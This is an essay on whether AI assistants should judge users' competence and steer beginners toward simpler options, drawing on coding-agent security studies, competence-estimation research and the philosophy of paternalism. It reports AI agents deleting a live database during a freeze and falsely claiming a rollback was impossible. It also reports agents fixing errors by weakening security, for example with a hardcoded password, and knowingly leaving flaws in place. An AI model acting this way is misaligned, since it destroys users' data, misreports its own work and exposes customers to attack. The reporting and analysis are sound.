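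Older data suggest that programming experience matters more. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) analyzes code that 160,097 developers posted on GitHub, a code-sharing site, using a model the researchers trained to recognize AI-written functions. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, according to the Complexity Science Hub, the Vienna institute that led the study. Yet AI use increased experienced programmers' commits (saved changes to code) by 6.2% and had no meaningful effect on the others' output, according to Corvinus University of Budapest, where one of the researchers works.

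The study compared each developer with themselves at different levels of AI use, which controls for fixed differences in talent. But in a 2025 draft, Daniotti and colleagues acknowledged that their design wasn't ideal for establishing cause. Commits also measure quantity rather than quality, and the data end in 2024, before coding agents spread. Everyone in the sample could already program to some degree, so the results provide little evidence about the potter. Agents may have made programming experience less valuable since then, but the two studies measured such different things that comparing them can't show whether they have.

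Experience still seems to affect how people check the result. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who practice *vibe coding*, which means describing software in ordinary language and judging it mainly by running it. A third were non-programmers, a third novices and a third professionals. All three groups saw similar weaknesses in the code, including that it could look right but hide deeper problems. But about 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-programmers. Non-programmers were also the most likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

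These are self-reports, but they suggest that warning beginners about AI-written code won't help much, because beginners already know the risk but lack the skill to act on it. Fawzy and colleagues found that people who spent more hours coding without AI checked more often, whichever group they were in. Once the analysis accounted for such habits, being a professional made no clear difference.

### Flaws that the owner can't see

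The potter would soon notice a wrong price, but security flaws are much harder to spot. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 web applications that people had built almost entirely with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds apps from descriptions, and had put online. They found exploitable flaws in 91% of the applications and rated about two-thirds of the 1,186 flaws high or critical in severity. In 64% of the applications, users could reach data or functions that should have been off limits, and about half had faulty log-in. In one application, the agent left a note to add the password check later but never added it.

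More than half of the flaws broke rules that the user's request hadn't mentioned, such as the requirement to check permissions on the server. A shop with such a flaw works normally for honest customers, so the potter would have no reason to suspect anything. A hosted service takes over log-in and customer data, so security is the best argument for recommending one.

Deng and colleagues didn't measure the builders' skill or audit similar applications written by hand, so their study doesn't show that engineers would have done better. OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security* (2026) reports that over 5,000 AI-built apps, often made by non-experts, exposed sensitive data, but it doesn't compare them with experts' apps either. Providers also make mistakes, as The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* shows. Still, a provider has staff who can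 fix a security flaw for all its customers at once, while the potter has only the agent.

Deng and colleagues also recreated 70 of the situations in which an agent had introduced a flaw. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on them three times under each of eight conditions. Four of the conditions show how much the wording and the model matter.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
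| Short, non-expert request to the mid-level model | 25.7% |
| The same request, adding that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| A professional-sounding request with detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
| The short request to the strongest model | 26.2% |

The detailed instructions seem to have done harm because the agent followed them too literally and used less of its own judgment about security. A beginner who imitates an expert's request may therefore get a less secure shop. The addition that helped most requires no expertise, so an assistant could include it for every user. But it didn't eliminate the problem. In about a fifth of the runs where the flaw came back, the agent had recognized the risk and still left the code insecure.

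### When a beginner can manage a custom system

Custom software is reasonably safe for beginners when they can see its mistakes and easily undo them. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who made an app for managing school trips, a problem from her own workplace. She wrote the specification, tested the app and had its bugs corrected. She knew what the app was supposed to do, so she could tell when it did something else. One success doesn't show how often this works, and passing her tests wouldn't rule out hidden security flaws. But the mug designer is a similar case as long as it stores no personal data, because the worst likely result is a badly designed mug.

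A database of customers' addresses is different. If log-in stops working, the potter can ask the agent to fix it, and the agent often will. But Deng and colleagues traced 8.4% of the flaws to repairs in which an agent removed a visible error by weakening a security control. In one case, the agent got around a log-in error by adding a second way to log in, with a fixed password written into the code. The potter would see only that log-in worked again. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blogs, forum posts and similar sources, calls people who can build software but can't debug it "vulnerable developers".

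A beginner who wants such a system anyway should arrange in advance for someone to maintain it. An assistant can ask who will fix the system if the agent can't, without having to judge the user's skill. A potter whose sister is an engineer may have more reliable help than an engineer about to travel for six months.

### Approving and interrupting

Supervising an agent also means deciding what it may do without asking. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99. It found that they planned the work, actively supervised agents and gave them only a few tasks at a time. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 agent-written changes that software projects had accepted. Developers on the edges of a project tended to accept changes even when the checks were incomplete, while core developers engaged more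 deeply in reviews.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reports. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual steps and watch for signs of trouble instead. Part of the gap in interruptions may just reflect longer turns, which give users more to interrupt. In Anthropic's later study, an expert's prompt typically set off 12 actions and a novice's only five.

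Beginners now give coding agents more autonomy by default. Since August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In this mode a classifier screens the agent's actions, so the user doesn't have to approve each one. That may be an improvement for the potter, who gets very little protection from approving commands they can't read. But the potter also has to notice when to step in, which new users have done less often than experienced ones.

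### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a tech entrepreneur, was building an app with an agent from Replit, an online coding service. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually.

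*Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, published by Lemkin's company SaaStr, mentions eleven warnings in capital letters that failed to stop the agent from changing code. But it says the biggest problem was that the test and live versions of the app shared one database, which the team hadn't realized. Because the database was shared, an agent working on the test version could destroy real data.

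Recommending a simpler tool to Lemkin might not have helped, because Replit already took few steps and didn't require a programmer. But it wasn't robust, since a single bad command could reach live data. A ready-made database service that no agent could alter would have prevented the loss, but Lemkin would have had to give up the custom app. Separate test and live databases would have protected the data and let him keep the app.

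Replit soon introduced that separation automatically for everyone, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. Each published app now gets its own live database, according to Replit's *Development and production*. Competence did matter after the deletion, because someone who knew how database backups work might have doubted the agent's claim about the rollback sooner. Lemkin told Fortune that they would challenge it next time.

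### Safeguards that experts need too

Experienced engineers have suffered similar losses, which is the best argument against reserving safeguards for beginners. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using Claude Code to update a website. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Grigorev explains that the agent had replaced the current record of the servers with an older one, which also listed a live platform for online courses. Grigorev didn't notice, and when the agent ran a command to delete temporary duplicates, it also destroyed the platform and its database.

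Backups aren't always enough either. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live data of PocketOS, a startup. This also deleted the backups, because they were on the same storage volume. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company's system allowed the deletion in one step, without asking for confirmation.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running commands or reading secret files, without looking closely. So did 67% of less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or bad practices involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against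 43%), perhaps because they relied on agents more in ways the survey didn't capture. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes such lapses to "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention.

An assistant should therefore recommend a separate test copy, backups stored elsewhere and reversible changes to everyone. These precautions take an expert little effort, especially if the agent sets them up, and they make complex strategies safer for beginners. If they cut the cost of a serious failure from $6,000 to $2,000, the break-even chance for the shop with the $1,500 feature falls from 0.76 to 0.51, and the potter could reasonably choose the custom shop too. But backups can only restore lost data, such as deleted orders, and can't undo a leak of customers' addresses, so the potter should still leave log-in and customer data to a hosted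 service. The engineer could reasonably run them if the project needs it.

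## Can an assistant tell how competent a user is?

An assistant can recommend the hosted service to the potter and the custom shop to the engineer only if it can tell which of them is asking. It often has just a sentence or two to go on, and any signal it uses can mislead.

| Signal | Why it may reveal competence | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Experts use more technical terms | Beginners can paste them in, and experts may write plainly |
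| The question asked | Experts tend to ask about exceptions and trade-offs | An expert may want a simple overview, for instance to teach a class |
| Errors | A false belief reveals a gap | Some errors come from haste, and a short question has little room for any |
| Past conversations | A long record covers more ground | People ask about what they don't know |
| Work shown | Code or a calculation shows skill in use | Someone else, or another AI, may have produced it |
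| Stated credentials | Training usually brings knowledge | The claim may be false, out of date or about another field |
| Typing | People type familiar terms faster and more evenly | Tiredness, a new keyboard or a motor impairment also changes typing |

### Past conversations

A long message history doesn't necessarily show an assistant how competent a user is. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, had seven language models estimate people's knowledge from years of messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The 27 participants then rated themselves from 0 to 100 on the skills the models had identified. The models' average error against these ratings ranged from 21 points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 33 for GPT-4o. Errors tended to be large for people who had written very little, but beyond that minimum, more messages didn't help, perhaps because many workplace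 messages just acknowledge something or arrange a meeting.

Some of the error may come from the self-ratings. The method also raises privacy concerns, because the researchers had to send a company's internal messages to outside AI providers. The participants consented, but the researchers note that many organizations wouldn't allow this.

*Clarify User Expertise* gives two examples of how a user's conversation history can mislead. A method that relied on this history underrated a computer science user whose past questions looked like quiz items, and overrated a chemistry user of the same level whose past questions contained advanced terms.

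### Judging from one question

In the same paper, Zhihong Cao and Chen Huang tested whether GPT-4o could judge expertise from a single question. They took 50 hard exam questions from many academic subjects and 50 school science questions, and presented each as if a user had asked it. GPT-4o rated the user's expertise five times for each question, choosing one of the five Dreyfus levels, from novice to expert, or "unknown".

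The researchers measured how well the five runs agreed with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. It compares the observed agreement, P, with the agreement expected by chance, E:

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E).

P is the share of pairs of runs that give a question the same label, averaged over all the questions. E is how often two labels would match if the model assigned them at random in the same overall proportions. For example, if P is 0.60 and E is 0.32, kappa is 0.28/0.68, or about 0.41. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

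| How GPT-4o made the judgment | Exam questions: kappa | Exam questions: "unknown" | School science: kappa | School science: "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 0.41 | 28% | 0.31 | 83% |
| Reasoned step by step first | 0.28 | 26% | 0.70 | 90% |
| Took a majority vote of several answers | 0.85 | 32% | 0.75 | 87% |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it often gave the same question different labels. Voting made the labels more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The test had no users and therefore no right answers, so it could measure only consistency. "Unknown" may have been the best reply, since a school science question could come from a pupil or from a physicist planning a lesson.

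A later test by Cao and Huang could measure accuracy because each question came from a simulated user with an assigned level. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, was more consistent than GPT-4o when it answered directly, with a kappa of nearly 0.6, and it never answered "unknown". But it was right only 20% to 22% of the time, about the same as random guessing among five levels, because the questions didn't contain the information needed to identify the user's level.

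### Asking before advising

Cao and Huang then built a system that asks the user questions before answering. It chooses what to ask and how to phrase it, and uses the replies to fill in a short form about what the user knows and how they reason. In one example, a simulated user asks why telescopes with large apertures can see fainter objects. The system asks what light-gathering power is and how it differs from magnification. The user replies that they had thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. After one more question, which compares collecting light to collecting rainwater, the system rates the user as an advanced beginner.

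The system asked an average of 1.2 questions. The researchers tested it with users simulated by GPT-4o Mini and with ten graduate students, who acted out each of the five levels. The table shows how often the estimated level was right.

| Model and questions | From the question alone | After asking, simulated users | After asking, people playing a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exam | 16% | 77% | 69% |
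| GPT-4o, school science | 20% | 87% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, exam | 20% | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, school science | 22% | 79% | 56% |

The paper describes this as nearly a threefold improvement. Its figures for simulated users show accuracy averaging 288% higher than that of the strongest earlier method, or nearly four times as high.

Choosing between a simple and a complex strategy requires less precision than choosing among five levels. Suppose the bottom two levels are beginners and the top two are experts, and the assistant recommends the complex strategy only to users it places in the top two. By that standard, GPT-4o correctly classified 123 of 132 simulated users (93%) in the published results. In eight of the nine mistakes, it underrated an expert. On the exam questions, it gave the top rating to only one of 14 simulated experts.

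These figures probably overstate how well the system works. The researchers told each simulated user which concepts someone at its level would know. They gave the students, all from computer science and AI, a similar list, a description of each level and sample replies, so the students were displaying the same differences the system looks for. A real beginner may know one advanced fact and lack a basic one, or may bluff. The questions also tested academic knowledge, and someone who can explain how insulin works may still forget to inject it.

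### Shoppers with measured knowledge

*RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) used real differences in knowledge. Participants chatted with a shopping assistant about bicycles, laptops, digital cameras, running shoes or smartwatches. Each one read a short story, such as one about photographing birds at a nature reserve, and tried to find the product that best suited the story. Before the chat, they took a true-or-false test about that type of product. The researchers called the bottom fifth of scorers novices, the top fifth experts and everyone else intermediate.

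Language models then predicted each person's group from the transcript. General-purpose models were right 21% to 49% of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. A smaller model that the researchers had trained on some of the conversations did best, at 52%. Since about 60% of participants were intermediate by definition, an assistant that always guessed "intermediate" would have scored higher. That guess would be useless for tailoring advice, but the comparison shows how little the models extracted from the transcripts.

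On average, experts mentioned 9.0 technical features per conversation and novices 6.8, and experts' messages were about three words longer. These differences are too small to tell whether a particular user is an expert. The task may also have hidden some of the difference, because everyone learned from the story what to look for. The general-purpose models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, are well behind today's best, though no one has yet shown that newer ones do better on these conversations.

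Participants' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores. Self-described novices found the right product 44% of the time, compared with 36% for self-described experts. Kostric and colleagues take this as evidence that people with little competence overestimate themselves, but they report no significance test, and some products were much easier to find than others. The weak relationship between self-ratings and test scores is better evidence against relying on self-ratings.

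### Adding keystrokes

How a user types might give evidence of competence that the text alone doesn't. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded 40 students as they typed 1,270 questions to a chatbot about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise on each question from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 the text of a question, details of how the student had typed each word, and ten of the same student's other questions with their ratings.

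| What GPT-4.1 used, besides the ten rated questions | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| Text and typing | 0.40 |
| Text only | 0.49 |
| Typing only | 0.79 |

One student who claimed to be an expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling computer processes. From the text alone, GPT-4.1 rated the student a novice because the request was so broad. It corrected the rating to expert when it also had data showing that the student typed the technical terms smoothly. With only the typing data, it overrated a chemistry beginner who typed fluently.

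Park and colleagues report an error of 0.40, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method they tried. But just over half of the questions had a novice rating, so always guessing "novice" would have given an average error of 0.95. Most of the improvement probably came from the ten rated questions, since text alone reduced the error to 0.49. A new user has no rated questions, and accuracy fell when the examples came from other people. The system was worst at recognizing experts, who had rated only 45 of the questions.

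The students rated their own expertise, and RecQuest gives some reason to distrust self-ratings. However, students who rated themselves higher tended to do better on a quiz afterward. In chemistry, those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged 7.3 out of 9, while those who called themselves novices averaged 5.1. Students may be better at judging their knowledge of a subject they have taken exams in than shoppers are at judging their knowledge of cameras.

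Keystroke timing can help identify a person, and it may disadvantage people with motor impairments or unfamiliar equipment. Park and colleagues suggest processing it on the user's own device. Their system also used keystrokes that the student had deleted before starting the final question. Leaving those out raised the error only from 0.398 to 0.403, so an assistant could avoid that intrusion with almost no loss of accuracy. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting, which ordinary users often do.

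### How often must the assistant be right?

In the payoff model, the simple strategy is worth 60 points to everyone, and the complex one averages 44 for beginners and 92 for experts. Suppose half the users are beginners and the assistant classifies each user correctly with probability q. The averages are then

- beginners: 60q + 44(1 − q) = 44 + 16q
- experts: 92q + 60(1 − q) = 60 + 32q
- everyone: 52 + 24q.

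Recommending the complex strategy to everyone averages 68. Tailoring beats that only if q is greater than (68 − 52)/24, or 2/3.

The requirement is stricter when failure does more damage. Suppose a user loses 100 points when the complex strategy fails, instead of ending up with 20. The complex strategy then averages −40 for beginners and 80 for experts, and the best uniform advice is the simple strategy, which averages 60. Tailoring averages 10 + 60q, so it beats uniform advice only if q is greater than 5/6.

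| Users classified correctly | Average when failure leaves 20 points | Average when failure costs 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | 40 |
| 70% | 68.8 | 52 |
| 80% | 71.2 | 58 |
| 90% | 73.6 | 64 |
| 100% | 76 | 70 |
| No classification, best uniform advice | 68 | 60 |

An assistant that is right 80% of the time should therefore tailor its advice when failure is mild, but not when it is severe. The required accuracy also depends on the mix of users. If nine in ten are beginners, the assistant must be right more than about 82% of the time even when failure is mild.

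GPT-4o's 93% accuracy with simulated users would be enough in all of these cases. The shopping study suggests that an assistant that only reads an ordinary conversation may fall well short. Neither study tested people choosing between strategies, so it is still unknown how accurate an assistant would be in practice.

A single q also treats both kinds of mistake as equally likely, though they aren't equally harmful. When the penalty for failure is 100 points, a beginner given the complex strategy scores 100 points lower on average than with the simple one, while an expert given the simple strategy scores only 20 points lower than with the complex one. The assistant should then recommend the complex strategy only if the probability that the user is an expert is above 5/6. When failure is mild, that threshold falls to 1/3. An assistant that can estimate this probability for each user can therefore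 give most users the simple strategy and still recommend the complex one to the few whose expertise is clear.

Older data suggest that assistants may instead assume too much expertise. In the Copilot conversations from 2024, Palta and colleagues also had a language model estimate how expert a user Copilot seemed to be addressing. That level was above the user's own in 57% of conversations and below it in only 4%. These estimates concern the wording of the replies, but an assistant that made the same assumptions when choosing strategies would often give beginners complex ones.

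### What a question is worth

Asking users about their competence can add at most the difference between perfectly tailored advice and the best uniform advice. On average, that is 76 − 68 = 8 points per user when failure is mild and 70 − 60 = 10 points when it is severe. In the mild case, the assistant would otherwise recommend the complex strategy to everyone, so asking helps only beginners, who gain 16 points each. In the severe case, it helps only experts, who gain 20 each. The other half of users spend time answering and get the same advice they would have got without the question.

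A question that raises accuracy to only 90% is worth less, at 5.6 points in the mild case and 4 in the severe one. Whether that justifies taking a minute of the user's time depends on the stakes. The assistant should certainly ask if a point is worth ten dollars, but it should just answer if a point is worth a cent.

### Alternatives to guessing

The easiest alternative is to ask users how expert they are. Despite their problems, self-ratings may be good enough for adjusting explanations. In a follow-up by Park and colleagues, 16 of the students rated answers to their own earlier questions. Answers tailored to the students' self-ratings averaged 4.01 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.98 for those tailored to the system's estimates and 3.59 for those tailored to neither. Asking worked about as well as recording keystrokes and was far less intrusive. But when choosing a strategy where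 a mistake would be expensive, an assistant should ask about something more specific than general expertise, such as whether the user has sold a fund at a loss before and what other accounts they hold.

A short task gives stronger evidence of competence. Tutoring systems already use such tasks. In *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues* (2026), a language model judges a student's ability from a dialogue about one diagnostic math question. For a financial or medical strategy, the task should test the step where a mistake does lasting damage. For example, an assistant could ask an investor which of four purchases would trigger the wash-sale rule.

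One such question may not be enough. Suppose experts answer it correctly 95% of the time and beginners guess correctly 25% of the time. If the assistant recommends the complex strategy to everyone who passes, the average is 73.2 points when failure is mild, which is better than giving everyone the same advice. When failure loses 100 points, the average is only 57, which is worse than giving everyone the simple strategy. Requiring two correct answers raises it to about 66, provided that beginners who guess the first answer correctly are no more likely to guess the second. Users can also get the answers from another chatbot, and some will resent being tested.

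Observed results are better evidence still, because they show what the user does after the conversation ends. An assistant could start a new investor on a single fund and check a year later whether they had kept contributing and left the fund alone when prices fell. It should give more weight to what the user did than to what they earned, since a careless investor can have a lucky year. This approach is slow, and either the assistant must remember the user or the user must bring records. It works better for strategies that people can upgrade later, such as insulin plans, than for one-time decisions.

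An assistant can also rely on verified professional accounts. One current professional workspace is ChatGPT for Healthcare, which OpenAI sells to health organizations. ASCO AI in Oncology's *New EHR Connection Allows Clinicians to Query Patient Charts Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that clinicians can now use it to consult patient records and public clinical data. The health organization connects ChatGPT to the records it has authorized (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November 2026, OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare* announced improved clinical answers, new plugins, and agents that can operate other healthcare software.

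These accounts mainly unlock data and tools, which can improve advice however skilled the clinician is. An employer presumably knows its staff's jobs better than a chatbot could guess them, so the account is good evidence of the user's role but weaker evidence of competence on a particular question. For example, a hospital's account holders may include a surgeon who hasn't adjusted an insulin dose since medical school. An assistant would still need to ask that surgeon a question or two before recommending a complex insulin plan.

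## Is it paternalistic to steer a beginner to the simpler option?

An assistant could judge a user's competence correctly and still be wrong to act on that judgment. Suppose it knows that the potter can't maintain a custom shop, but the potter wants one anyway. Under a widely used definition by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Steering the potter to the hosted service is for the potter's good, so whether it is paternalistic depends mainly on whether it interferes with the potter's choice.

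### Recommending, ranking, omitting and refusing

| What the assistant does | What the potter learns | What the potter can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the hosted service and explains why | Both options and the assistant's view of them | Choose either, with the assistant's help |
| Lists the hosted service first and the custom shop second | Both options, but perhaps not that the order is a judgment | Choose either, with the assistant's help |
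| Describes only the hosted service | One option | Choose the custom shop only after hearing of it elsewhere |
| Refuses to build the custom shop | That this assistant won't help | Hire a programmer or try another assistant |

A recommendation takes nothing away from the potter, who asked for one. A ranking has a little more influence, because people tend to pick what comes first, but the potter still sees both options. If the assistant refuses to help with the custom shop, the potter loses one way to get it built. That matters little if another assistant will help, but a lot if every leading assistant refuses and the potter can't afford a programmer.

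Omission is harder to judge, since no answer can list every way for a potter to open a shop. Leaving out an option becomes interference when the potter would want to know about it and the assistant omits it because it doesn't trust the potter to decide. The potter can't object or look elsewhere without knowing that something is missing, so in that respect it would be better for the assistant to refuse openly to discuss the option.

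Seana Shiffrin argued in 2000 that people act paternalistically when they substitute their judgment for someone else's, on a matter that is properly that person's, because they think their own is better. This doesn't require interference, so by her standard even advice can be paternalistic. An assistant might, for instance, present the hosted service as the only sensible choice because it assumes the potter couldn't weigh two options. Giving reasons makes a recommendation easier to defend, because the potter can examine and reject them.

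### Mill's unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use compulsion against an adult only to prevent harm to others, not for the person's own good. But he expressly allowed people to reason with someone who is making a mistake, to persuade them and even to plead with them, so he would have had no objection to an assistant that urges the potter to use the hosted service. Mill opposed compulsion partly because outsiders rely on general assumptions, which may be wrong or may not fit the case. An assistant that has inferred incompetence from two sentences runs the same risk.

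Mill made an exception for a person who is about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn them. An officer may seize them and turn them back, because they don't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the officer should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

A chatbot nearly always has time to warn the user, and the potter's 30% chance of a serious failure each year is a risk rather than a certainty. On Mill's view, the assistant should explain the risk and then help. A coding agent about to delete a live database is closer to Mill's exception. Jason Lemkin's team didn't know that their live data was at risk, and the damage took one command. An agent that stops and asks in such a case does what the officer does, and it can let the user go ahead a moment later.

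Mill's principle protects choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. A leak of addresses would harm the potter's customers, so an assistant that won't put an insecure log-in online is protecting other people, which isn't paternalism. The same reason applies to the engineer, because a faulty log-in would expose the engineer's customers just as much.

### Choices that are not informed enough

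Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, developed Mill's exception in *Harm to Self* (1986). *Soft paternalism* allows interference with a person's choice only when the choice is not sufficiently informed or voluntary, or briefly, to find out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* allows interference even with free and fully informed choices, to protect the people who make them. Feinberg accepted soft paternalism and rejected hard paternalism.

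An investor who wants to sell a fund at a loss may not know that purchases in a retirement account can trigger the wash-sale rule. In that case the plan rests on a mistake, so soft paternalism would allow an adviser to do more than mention the rule, perhaps by holding the order until the investor has read about it. If the investor understands the rule and still wants to sell, soft paternalism no longer justifies interfering.

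Most beginners' choices differ from this one because being bad at something doesn't make the choice to try it any less voluntary. The potter may understand the 30% risk and still want a custom shop in order to learn to program. The payoff model leaves out the value of learning unless the adviser asks about it and adds it to the points. Without asking, the adviser may call an unusual choice irrational.

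Beginners who don't realize they are beginners present a different problem. Someone who puts their chance of carrying out a plan at 90% when it is 30% has misjudged one of the most important facts about the plan. Soft paternalism supports telling them. The assistant's estimate may also be wrong. It should therefore explain the basis for its estimate so the user can correct it.

### Helping the error-prone at little cost to the skilled

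Colin Camerer and four colleagues, most of them economists, proposed a test for such measures in 2003. They called a regulation *asymmetrically paternalistic* if it greatly benefits people who make errors and costs everyone else little or nothing. One of their examples is a cooling-off period, which lets buyers cancel a purchase within a few days. Leaving aside the effect on companies' profits, a measure passes if

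pB > (1 − p)C + I,

where p is the share of people who make the error, B is what each of them gains, C is what each of the others loses, and I is the cost per person of running the measure.

Giving everyone the simple strategy first, and the complex one on request, looks promising if enough experts ask. In the payoff model with equal numbers of beginners and experts, each beginner gains 16 points compared with a policy of recommending the complex strategy to everyone. Suppose every expert asks for the complex strategy, no beginner does, and the time and annoyance of asking lowers an expert's payoff by one point. The average payoff then rises by 7.5 points. But an expert who never asks loses 32 points, so if half the experts never ask, the average falls by a quarter of a point.

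Steering users to the simpler strategy does little harm to experts only if they know they can ask for a more complex one. One sentence mentioning the complex strategy may be enough, but if an assistant hides it to protect beginners, experts lose its full benefit.

Camerer and colleagues offered their test partly to persuade people who distrust paternalism, and it works best on people willing to weigh one group's gains against another's losses. Someone who agrees with Mill would first ask whether the measure compels anyone. A default that users can change with one message doesn't, so the two approaches rarely conflict over ordinary advice. They conflict when an adviser refuses to give information. If refusing to describe options trading saved many beginners from large losses and merely irritated a few experts, the refusal could pass Camerer and colleagues' test, but Mill would still object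 to it.

### Should riskier choices demand more capacity?

Doctors override a patient's choice only when the patient lacks the capacity to decide. In *Deciding for Others* (1989), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued that the riskier a choice is compared with the alternatives, the more capacity a patient should need to make it. A patient with suspected meningitis needs only a little capacity to agree to a spinal tap, which is fairly safe and may save their life, but a patient with appendicitis needs a great deal to refuse a simple operation, because refusing could kill them.

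On this *sliding scale*, the same patient may have enough capacity to accept the appendix operation but not enough to refuse it. Critics object that accepting and refusing are answers to the same question and require the patient to understand the same facts. If capacity depends on what the patient decides, a doctor can practise hard paternalism by judging the patient incapable whenever the two disagree.

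Defenders can reply that wrongly judging a patient to have capacity is worse when the choice is dangerous, so the doctor should be surer before accepting a refusal that could be fatal. This is a better argument, but it changes the scale so that a more dangerous choice requires more evidence of capacity, while the capacity required stays the same.

An assistant can follow a similar rule when giving advice without raising the same objection. As in the payoff model, it should be surer of a user's expertise before recommending the complex strategy when failure would be severe. This rule determines only what the assistant recommends, not what the user may choose, so nobody loses a right by failing to meet it.

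Capacity in Buchanan and Brock's sense is also different from skill at carrying out a strategy. The patient who forgets injections can still decide about treatment. An assistant confuses the two if it treats a user's poor skill as a reason to take over the decision.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even an adviser who leaves the choice to the user has to decide whether to recommend the option that would be best if carried out well or the one that is best given how the user will probably carry it out. Philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades, though mostly about moral obligations.

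Their standard case is Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter used a well-known variation in 1986. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Procrastinate to review a paper the student will soon present as a job talk.

| What Procrastinate does | What happens to the student |
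|---|---|
| Agrees and reviews the paper | Gets a first-rate job offer |
| Declines | Gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer |
| Agrees but never reviews the paper | Gets no offer |

Procrastinate can agree to write the review and then write it. But if she agrees, she won't write it, though nothing will prevent her. *Actualists* think that she should decline, because the outcome would be better than if she agreed. *Possibilists* think that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course open to her.

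The three outcomes rank in the same order as the complex strategy done well, the simple strategy, and the complex strategy done badly. Calculating with c, the chance that a user carries out the complex strategy properly, is close to actualist reasoning. The main difference is that philosophers usually assume there is a definite fact about what the person would do, while an adviser has only a probability.

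Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, put numbers on another example. Alice can go to her ex-partner's wedding and stay sober (worth +20), go and drink (−20), or decline and work on a research paper (+15). They stipulate that she would drink if she accepted, so actualists would have her decline. For a friend who knows only Alice's odds, the break-even chance of staying sober is

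c = (15 + 20) / (20 + 20) = 0.875.

Alice has a good alternative and a lot to lose, so the friend should advise her to go only if she is very likely to stay sober.

Both views have an awkward consequence. If Procrastinate agrees, as possibilists think she should, the student gets no job. Possibilists such as Patricia Greenspan and Michael Zimmerman reply that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a conditional obligation to decline if she won't write it. Actualists seem to excuse her from helping the student merely because she tends to put things off.

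Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, think that Procrastinate ought to agree and write the review, but deny that she ought to agree. The first judgment compares whole courses of action, and the second compares only agreeing with declining. Many people find this combination strange, and it sounds contradictory in ethics, but it is quite ordinary in financial advice. A forgetful saver would do best to buy the five-fund mix and rebalance it every year, but it doesn't follow that they should buy the mix.

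### What a friend should tell her

Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend whether to agree to write the review. The friend knows that Procrastinate almost certainly won't write it, so it seems the friend should tell her to decline. Critics of possibilism object that if declining is the right advice, that must be what she ought to do.

Fred Feldman, a possibilist, denied that this follows. He held that advisers have their own obligation, which is to give whatever advice leads to the best result they can bring about. That advice is usually true, but sometimes, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "to advise in the best possible way, we must give false advice." He imagines a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, no adult should tell the child to turn right.

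So an adviser may be right to recommend something other than what the person ought to do. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet reached a similar conclusion with their model of advice that people only partly follow. Unlike theirs, Feldman's version raises a problem of honesty, because it lets the adviser say something false to get a good result. People could hardly trust an assistant that did this whenever it expected them to fail.

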